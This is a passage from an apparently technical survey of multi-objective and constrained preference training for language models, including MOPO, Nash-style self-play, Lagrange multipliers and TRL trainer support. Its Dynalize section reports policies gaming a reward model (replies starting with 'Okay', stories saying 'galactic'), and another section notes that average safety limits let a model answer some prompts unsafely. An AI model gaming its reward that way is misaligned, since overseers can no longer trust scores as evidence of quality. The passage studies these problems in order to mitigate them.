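For pair B, however, every weighted sum is highest at y = 0 or y = 1, apart from ties, so weights never select a response in between, but a limit on r₂ does. Whether those responses are useful depends on whether the limit applies to each response or to the average. At x = 0, the response y = 0.5 scores 0.25 on r₁ and −0.41 on r₂. A policy that chooses y = 0 half the time and y = 1 the other half averages 0.5 on r₁ and −0.35 on r₂, which is better on both. The comparison in the toy problem limits each response, whereas MOPO limits the average.

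### Results on language models

Agnihotri and colleagues trained five models, from the small phi-1.5 to Llama-3.1-8B, on dialogue and summarisation data and scored the results with reward models. The table shows normalised scores for Zephyr-7b-beta with three objectives. MODPO is a version of DPO for a weighted sum of rewards, and PARM uses one reward model for all objectives and takes the user's weights as input.

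| Training method | Helpful | Humour | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RLHF for harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO clearly improves on MODPO, but the comparison with PARM is mixed. PARM scores higher on harmlessness with all five base models, and with phi-1.5 it scores higher on all three objectives. When helpfulness and harmlessness are the only objectives, MOPO scores 0.53 and 0.51 with Zephyr, against 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM. With Mistral 7B, PARM scores slightly higher on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness. These two-objective scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.04.

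In a further experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues set lower and upper limits on the average length of Zephyr's responses. They measured length by token count, so they didn't need a judge to compare lengths. They report that the average fell within the range for every setting they tried, though individual responses could still fall outside it.

### What a fixed opponent changes

Zhang and colleagues, who developed PROSPER, object that MOPO sidesteps intransitive preferences. Against a fixed opponent, each response has one win rate per objective, and this number doesn't change during training. It therefore works exactly like a scalar reward, even if the preferences behind it form a cycle. (The small datasets on which Agnihotri and colleagues check MOPO's solutions contain conflicting and missing preferences, but no cycles.)

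The choice of opponent then matters a lot. In the cycle of 600, 400 and 200 tokens, suppose π₀ plays A half the time and B and C a quarter each. The win rates against π₀ are 0.5 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.55 for C. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy always plays C, although B beats C 70% of the time.

In return, the developer regains most of the convenience of reward training. The policy has an exact formula, and raising λ has the same smooth effect as in a weighted sum. Training can use stored comparisons and doesn't need a second policy. A floor can also be above 0.5, unlike one that must hold against every rival. The current model is a reasonable opponent if the developer wants to know whether a new model improves on it without becoming less safe.

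### A limit of 300 tokens in the cycle

We can also set a length limit within the preference game itself, using a multiplier that penalizes both players for length. The figures for the cycle below are our own calculations, not published results.

Without KL regularisation, the mean length jumps from 400 to 200 tokens at a multiplier of 0.1 per hundred tokens, as before. The mean can be exactly 300 only at 0.1, and only if the policy plays B and C half the time each. No rival that also averages at most 300 tokens can beat this policy. But at 0.1 every other mixture of B and C is an equilibrium too, so finding the right multiplier doesn't by itself produce the right policy.

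Suppose the algorithm solves the game after each change in λ and uses a step size of 0.03. λ starts at zero and rises to 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.12. At 0.12 the policy always plays C and averages 200 tokens, 100 under the limit, so λ falls back to 0.09. At 0.09 the policy plays B 93% of the time and averages 400 tokens, so λ rises to 0.12 again. λ keeps alternating between these two values, and the final policy averages 200 or 400 tokens depending on when training stops. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.1, but the mean length still jumps between 200 and 400.

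The average of the alternating policies is much better than either one. It plays A 2% of the time, B 47% and C 52%, with a mean length of 300 tokens. To use it, a developer could store several versions of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the models' parameters needs less storage, and Munos and colleagues do this in Nash-EMA, a variant of their algorithm. But averaging the parameters of a model that writes B and one that writes C may not give a model that writes each half the time.

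KL regularisation helps by making the mean length change gradually with λ instead of jumping. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.05, the mean length is about 300 tokens at λ = 0.1, where the policy plays B and C almost equally. Near that point, raising λ by 0.01 reduces the mean length by about 20 tokens. With a step size of 0.03, each update then removes about 60% of the remaining error in λ, and the multiplier settles. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller τ) makes the mean length more sensitive to λ. In this example, the multiplier settles only if the step size is below 2τ, so at τ = 0.01 a step size of 0.03 would make it oscillate again.

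Multipliers can cause oscillation in reward training too. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, warns that such methods often oscillate or enforce their limits only weakly. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a game where one player tries to raise a product and the other tries to lower it. For the product xy, the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of 0.1 times their gradients, they circle this point and are 64% further from it after 100 steps than when they started.

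Li and colleagues point out that standard methods guarantee convergence only for the average policy, but developers normally deploy the last one. Their method updates both the policy and the multiplier with a trial step based on a predicted next gradient, then a corrected step. They prove that the last policy converges if the algorithm can set every response's probability separately and some policy stays strictly within every limit. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The proofs use scalar rewards, so they don't cover the cycle.

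A fixed opponent also avoids the jump. If the opponent plays A, B and C equally often, all three win rates are 0.5, so only length matters. At τ = 0.05, the 300-token limit requires a multiplier of only 0.02, and the policy plays A, B and C about 12%, 27% and 62% of the time. But a policy that plays B and C equally often has the same average length and beats this one 53% of the time.

### Constrained versions of Nash learning

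A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no method that sets a length or safety limit in a preference game with two learning players. The search wasn't exhaustive, so one may exist.

The closest match is the multiplier that Ahmed and colleagues use to keep the worst-case preference model near the estimated one. Their convergence guarantee applies to the average over training steps. It also requires τ times the smallest allowed multiplier to be at least 1/4, so at τ = 0.05 the multiplier can't go below 5. A length limit couldn't use that minimum, because the right multiplier in the cycle is 0.1.

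*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies stability in the game without limits on secondary objectives. It identifies a possible source of instability in simple self-play, adds a proximal-point scheme to stabilise the updates, and proves that the last policy converges with high probability. Training in a constrained game would need to control this instability as well as any oscillation from the multiplier.

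Other constrained methods assume Bradley–Terry rewards. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) models the preferences of a target population and a protected group with a separate reward for each, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences within either group.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) addresses a practical problem with adding a multiplier to DPO. The data contain comparisons for reward and for cost, but none for the combination r − λc, which changes whenever λ does. The method first trains a model with DPO on the reward comparisons, then uses that model to supply the missing reward information. This avoids collecting new labels for each λ, but relies on the Bradley–Terry link between a DPO-trained model and a reward.

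### Limits on averages and limits on every response

A limit on average length lets the policy write long answers where they help most. In the cycle, a policy can average 300 tokens without writing a 300-token response. If the limit applied to every response, the policy could write only C, and its mean length would be 200 tokens.

This freedom is useful for length but dangerous for safety. In the constrained problem of Li and colleagues, the limit applies to an average over both prompts and responses. Suppose a developer allows unsafe answers at most 1% of the time. A model can meet this limit even if it always answers one kind of prompt unsafely, as long as such prompts make up 1% of the data. If the limit applies to a safety score instead, good responses can compensate for a terrible one. Nine responses that score 1 and one that scores −9 average zero, so they meet a minimum average of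 zero. Agnihotri's thesis cites systems that must obey constraints at all times, but its formal definition limits only the long-run average cost.

A developer can give each kind of prompt its own limit and multiplier, but this means more multipliers to adjust, and rare kinds of prompts provide little data for adjusting theirs. A limit on each individual response is closer to a gate, which makes any response that fails lose to any response that passes.

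With scalar rewards, a large enough penalty has a similar effect. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) subtracts K for every unsafe step in a sequence of actions. If a sequence has at most 100 steps and all other rewards lie between −1 and 1, a K above 200 ranks every safe sequence above every unsafe one. In the preference game, any penalty above 0.5 is enough. Lin and Brown also find that when a reward learned from crowd preferences is added to the reward for a new task, the results are sensitive to the weight between them. The learned reward contains people's other preferences as well as their shared concern for safety.

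When training includes a KL penalty, neither a gate nor a finite penalty rules out every unsafe response. A developer can enforce a token limit exactly by stopping generation at that length. To enforce a safety limit, the developer has to check each response before the user sees it, and any unsafe response that the check misses will still reach the user.

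## What becomes harder to adjust, monitor and reuse

Developers rarely get a trade-off right on the first attempt. Users may find a finished model too wordy, or the model may pick up a bad habit halfway through training. Developers who train on scalar rewards have established ways to deal with both problems, but some of these don't work when the training target is an equilibrium.

### Changing the trade-off after training

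The simplest fix is to train again with different weights. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MODPO, which adds the other objectives' reward differences to the DPO loss. MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum and used about a third of the compute. The developer can reuse the saved reward models, but each new set of weights still needs its own training run.

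With scalar rewards, it's possible to skip the retraining. Suppose one model has trained on reward r₁ and another on r₂, with the same reference policy and the same β. Each has the form π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), up to a constant. If we raise the first to the power w and the second to the power 1 − w, their product is

π₁(y)^w · π₂(y)^(1−w) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((w·r₁(y) + (1 − w)·r₂(y))/β).

This is exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum, for any w. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a practical version that chooses, at each step, the token with the highest product of the models' probabilities. The method is approximate because it works token by token. With three equally weighted objectives, it raised the overall reward by 12.8% compared with averaging the models' parameters. However, it has to run every model for each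 token, and it balanced harmlessness and humour less well than a model trained directly on the weighted sum.

The formula fails for equilibria. Let π₁ and π₂ be the equilibria of two games with win probabilities P₁ and P₂. The exponent of their product is

(w·P₁(y ≻ π₁) + (1 − w)·P₂(y ≻ π₂))/τ,

but the equilibrium π_w of the weighted game requires

(w·P₁(y ≻ π_w) + (1 − w)·P₂(y ≻ π_w))/τ.

Each model's scores come from comparisons with that model's own responses, and the combined policy is a different opponent from either of them.

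We can calculate the error in the cycle of 600, 400 and 200 tokens, with τ = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy. The mean length is 400 tokens at λ = 0 and 300 at λ = 0.1. If the formula worked, combining these two policies with equal powers would give the policy for λ = 0.05, which averages 362 tokens, but the combined policy averages 307. A policy that always plays B beats the combined policy 59% of the time, compared with 54% against the policy trained at λ = 0.05. The developer can still get an intermediate length by adjusting w, but the resulting policy isn't an equilibrium for the λ it is supposed to represent.

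The formula works again if both models were trained against the same fixed opponent, as in MOPO, because each response then has a fixed win rate on each objective.

A single model can also learn many trade-offs at once. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model called MAESTRO to follow weights given in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the algorithm draws a set of weights for each prompt and uses the weighted sum as the reward for the response. It also shifts the draws towards weights on which the model currently does badly. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights, and the model achieved the best range of trade-offs on most of the tasks tested.

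Conditioning on weights could also work in a preference game, as long as both players receive the same weights. But MAESTRO's method for identifying difficult weights would not work, because it relies on finding weights with a low average reward, and a policy that plays against itself averages one half on every criterion, whatever the weights are. The developer would have to measure performance against a fixed opponent.

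### Adding a penalty during a run

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, developed a method called Dynalize that writes new penalties while a model trains. The reward at any moment is

r(y) − 0.5 × (the number of active penalties that y triggers).

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward-model scores. It describes at most one new flaw in the high-scoring responses, and that description becomes a penalty. A smaller model then checks every training response against all the active penalties. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

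The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 responses each. The counselling benchmark is scored from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100.

| Task and training | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
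| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. Eventually, about 60% of counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other judges found a similar or larger advantage for Dynalize on counselling, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain that result.

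Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself by retraining it on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the flaws they had found. The policy then exploited the new reward model, mostly in different ways. This makes a good case for being able to add penalties during training.

Most of Dynalize would carry over to a preference game. Each penalty applies to a single response, so the developer can apply it to both players' responses, and the model that writes the penalties can look at which responses win most often. But the penalty weight would have to change. Near a tie, a penalty of 0.5 reward points per violation converts to about 0.12 in win probability. At that rate, five extra violations would outweigh even a unanimous preference.

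The effect of a new penalty is also harder to predict. In reward training with a KL penalty, adding a penalty of λ for a behaviour multiplies the odds of a response that shows it by exp(−λ/β) at the optimum. Suppose instead that there is no KL penalty and only response A in the cycle shows the behaviour. At λ = 0.1, the equilibrium plays A, B and C 33%, 50% and 17% of the time, so A is exactly as common as before. This happens because the penalty makes B more common, which makes C less common, and C is the response that beats A. Above λ = 0.2, A disappears. A developer who saw no change at 0.1 might wrongly conclude that the checker was failing to detect the behaviour.

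### Knowing whether training is working

In self-play, as within a group, the average win rate stays at one half however much the model improves. Penalties applied to both players cancel, so the average payoff doesn't reflect changes in length either. The developer therefore has to log each quantity separately, such as the mean number of tokens, the share of correct answers and the rate of each violation.

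Comparing each version of the model with the previous one can be misleading. Suppose a policy in the cycle moves from A to C, then to B, then back to A. Each version beats the one before it 70% of the time, yet after three updates the policy is back where it started. Comparing all four versions with A reveals the cycle, because their win rates are 50%, 70%, 30% and 50%. But a policy that trains to beat A could get worse against everything else, so it is safer to use a small panel of opponents that includes the starting model and some models from other developers.

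Hugging Face's TRL library provides some of these measurements. According to Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer*, the trainer logs how often the model's responses beat those of its training opponent, which is a mixture of the current model and the reference policy. This number can rise above one half, but it understates progress. If the opponent took half its responses from each model, a 90% win rate over the reference policy would appear as 70%. (Nash-MD mixes the two models token by token, so the actual relationship is less simple.)

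Online DPO samples two new responses from the current model at each step. Rising rewards for both the winning and losing responses don't necessarily show that the model is improving, although Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* treats them as a sign that it is. The reward here is the one implied by DPO, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Its average over the model's own responses is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so it rises as the model moves away from its starting point, whether or not judges like the new responses.

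Training with a scalar reward still requires outside checks. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, a developer who watched only the reward-model score would have kept training while the responses got worse. Adding penalties during training also makes the total reward hard to compare over time, since a new penalty can lower the total even if the responses don't change. But a saved reward model can still score every checkpoint on the same scale, with one call per response.

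### Errors in the preference model

A small error in the preference model can greatly change the equilibrium. Ahmed and colleagues study cycles in which two preferences are strong and the third is barely above one half. For example, suppose that X beats Y 53% of the time, Y beats Z 80% of the time, and Z beats X 80% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium plays X and Y about 48% of the time each and Z about 5%. If X actually beats Y only 47% of the time, Y is preferred to both X and Z, and the equilibrium always plays Y.

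Although the policy is unstable here, its performance is stable. Under the corrected preferences, the old mixture still wins at least 47% of the time against every rival. More generally, if no win probability is off by more than ε, then no policy's win rate against any rival is off by more than ε, so the equilibrium for the wrong preferences still wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time under the right ones. A developer who cares only about win rates can therefore tolerate small errors. But the same small error could double the average response length if X is a short answer and Y a long one, and it could change which safety rules the model breaks.

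Reward training has a version of this problem, since without a KL penalty a small error can switch the policy to a different response. With a KL penalty, the game is no more sensitive to errors than reward training. Let e(y) be the error in response y's score, measured in win probability against the current policy for the game and in reward points for reward training. For a small error in reward training, the standard deviation of the change in log π(y) is the standard deviation of e(y) divided by β. In the game, by the same calculation that limited the effect of λ, it is at most the standard deviation of e(y) divided by τ.

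Robust training protects against such errors but lowers performance when the preference model is accurate. Ahmed and colleagues compared their worst-case method with ordinary Nash training on 60 small games of the kind just described. When the worst-case error matched the error budget used in training, the robust policy did better in every game, by 0.016 to 0.049 in payoff (the win probability adjusted for the KL terms). But when the permitted error was only 0.05, the robust policy trained with the largest budget, 0.4, did worse than the ordinary one in every game. The error budget is one more setting for the developer to choose, and the right value depends on an error that is hard to measure.

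In a second test, the researchers generated eight continuations of each of 8,000 film reviews and simulated three groups of annotators, who preferred detailed, concise or balanced responses. They then varied the relative sizes of the groups. The robust policy beat the ordinary one under 77% to 99% of the resulting preferences, depending on the settings, but these percentages don't measure the size of its lead.

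### How many judgments training needs

A scalar reward model scores each response once per criterion, so K responses and m criteria need mK scores. Comparing every pair of responses on each criterion takes mK(K − 1)/2 judgments.

| Responses (K) | Criteria (m) | Scalar scores | Comparisons with one chosen response | Comparisons of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 35 | 140 |
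| 16 | 5 | 80 | 75 | 600 |

These counts understate the difference in compute, because each comparison includes two responses. With 16 responses and five criteria, judges process 1,200 responses in total instead of 80. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the total to 2,400.

Several choices reduce the computation required. Length and program checks apply to one response at a time, so adding them to a preference game needs no extra comparisons. A judge can also check several criteria in one call, as Dynalize's judge does with its penalties. However, the judge's answers on different criteria may then influence each other. The General Preference Model avoids most of the computation because it needs only one pass per response.

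Pairwise judgments are also harder to extend. If a developer has saved judgments for eight responses and later adds a ninth, a scalar model needs to produce only one new score per criterion, while a full set of pairwise judgments requires eight new comparisons per criterion.

### What the software supports

With scalar rewards, adding a term can take a single line of code. A GRPO example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* passes the trainer a list of two reward functions, one for accuracy and one for format. The online DPO trainer also accepts a list and adds up the rewards.

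That trainer can use either reward functions or a pairwise judge, but not both. It can penalize responses that reach the maximum length without finishing, but Hugging Face says this penalty "only works when using reward_funcs and not when using judge". A developer who replaces a reward model with a judge therefore loses the penalty, even if the setting stays in the configuration.

The Nash-MD trainer has moved further towards scalar rewards. In April 2025, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* showed how to replace the trainer's judge with a reward model. By August 2026, the trainer's listed options included reward functions, their weights and the penalty for unfinished responses, but no judge. With a single reward model, the win probabilities presumably come from differences between scores. If so, the preferences can't form a cycle, and the trainer runs a game-based algorithm on preferences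 that a scalar reward can already represent.

Developers can work around these limits. A custom judge could call an ordinary one and then make any unfinished response lose to a finished one, which makes the penalty all-or-nothing. For an adjustable penalty, a developer could write a reward function that compares the responses to each prompt and returns their win rates, which can then be added to other terms. This should be possible because the online DPO trainer passes reward functions whole lists of prompts and responses.

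### When a scalar weight is a clear dial

A scalar weight is easy to interpret only if the reward has a meaningful scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Dynalize's penalty of 0.5 offsets the advantage of a response that judges prefer 62% of the time. If a reward model doubles every difference, it still ranks all responses correctly, but the same penalty has half the effect. A test of how often the model picks the better response wouldn't detect this. Baldo and colleagues used 0.5 with two different reward models, so the penalty may not have been equally strict in both tasks. In a preference game, the unit is always win probability, but a miscalibrated preference model still changes the effect of λ.

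Preferences also have to be close to transitive. Ahmed and colleagues tested this for PairRM on summaries written by language models. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model differed from PairRM's win probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and 1.4% of groups of three summaries formed a cycle. For this judge and task, a scalar reward loses little accuracy and gives the developer a weight with predictable effects. Other judges may be less consistent. Even at 1.4%, if cycles occurred independently, about 55% of prompts with eight responses would have at least one cycle.

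Developers can run the same test before choosing a method by comparing every pair among several responses to a few hundred prompts, then fitting a scalar reward to the results. Where the preference cycles occur matters more than the average error. Cycles among poor responses have little effect on a trained policy, which rarely produces such responses, but cycles among the best responses are more serious because they make the exchange rate between tokens and quality depend on the reward model's training data.
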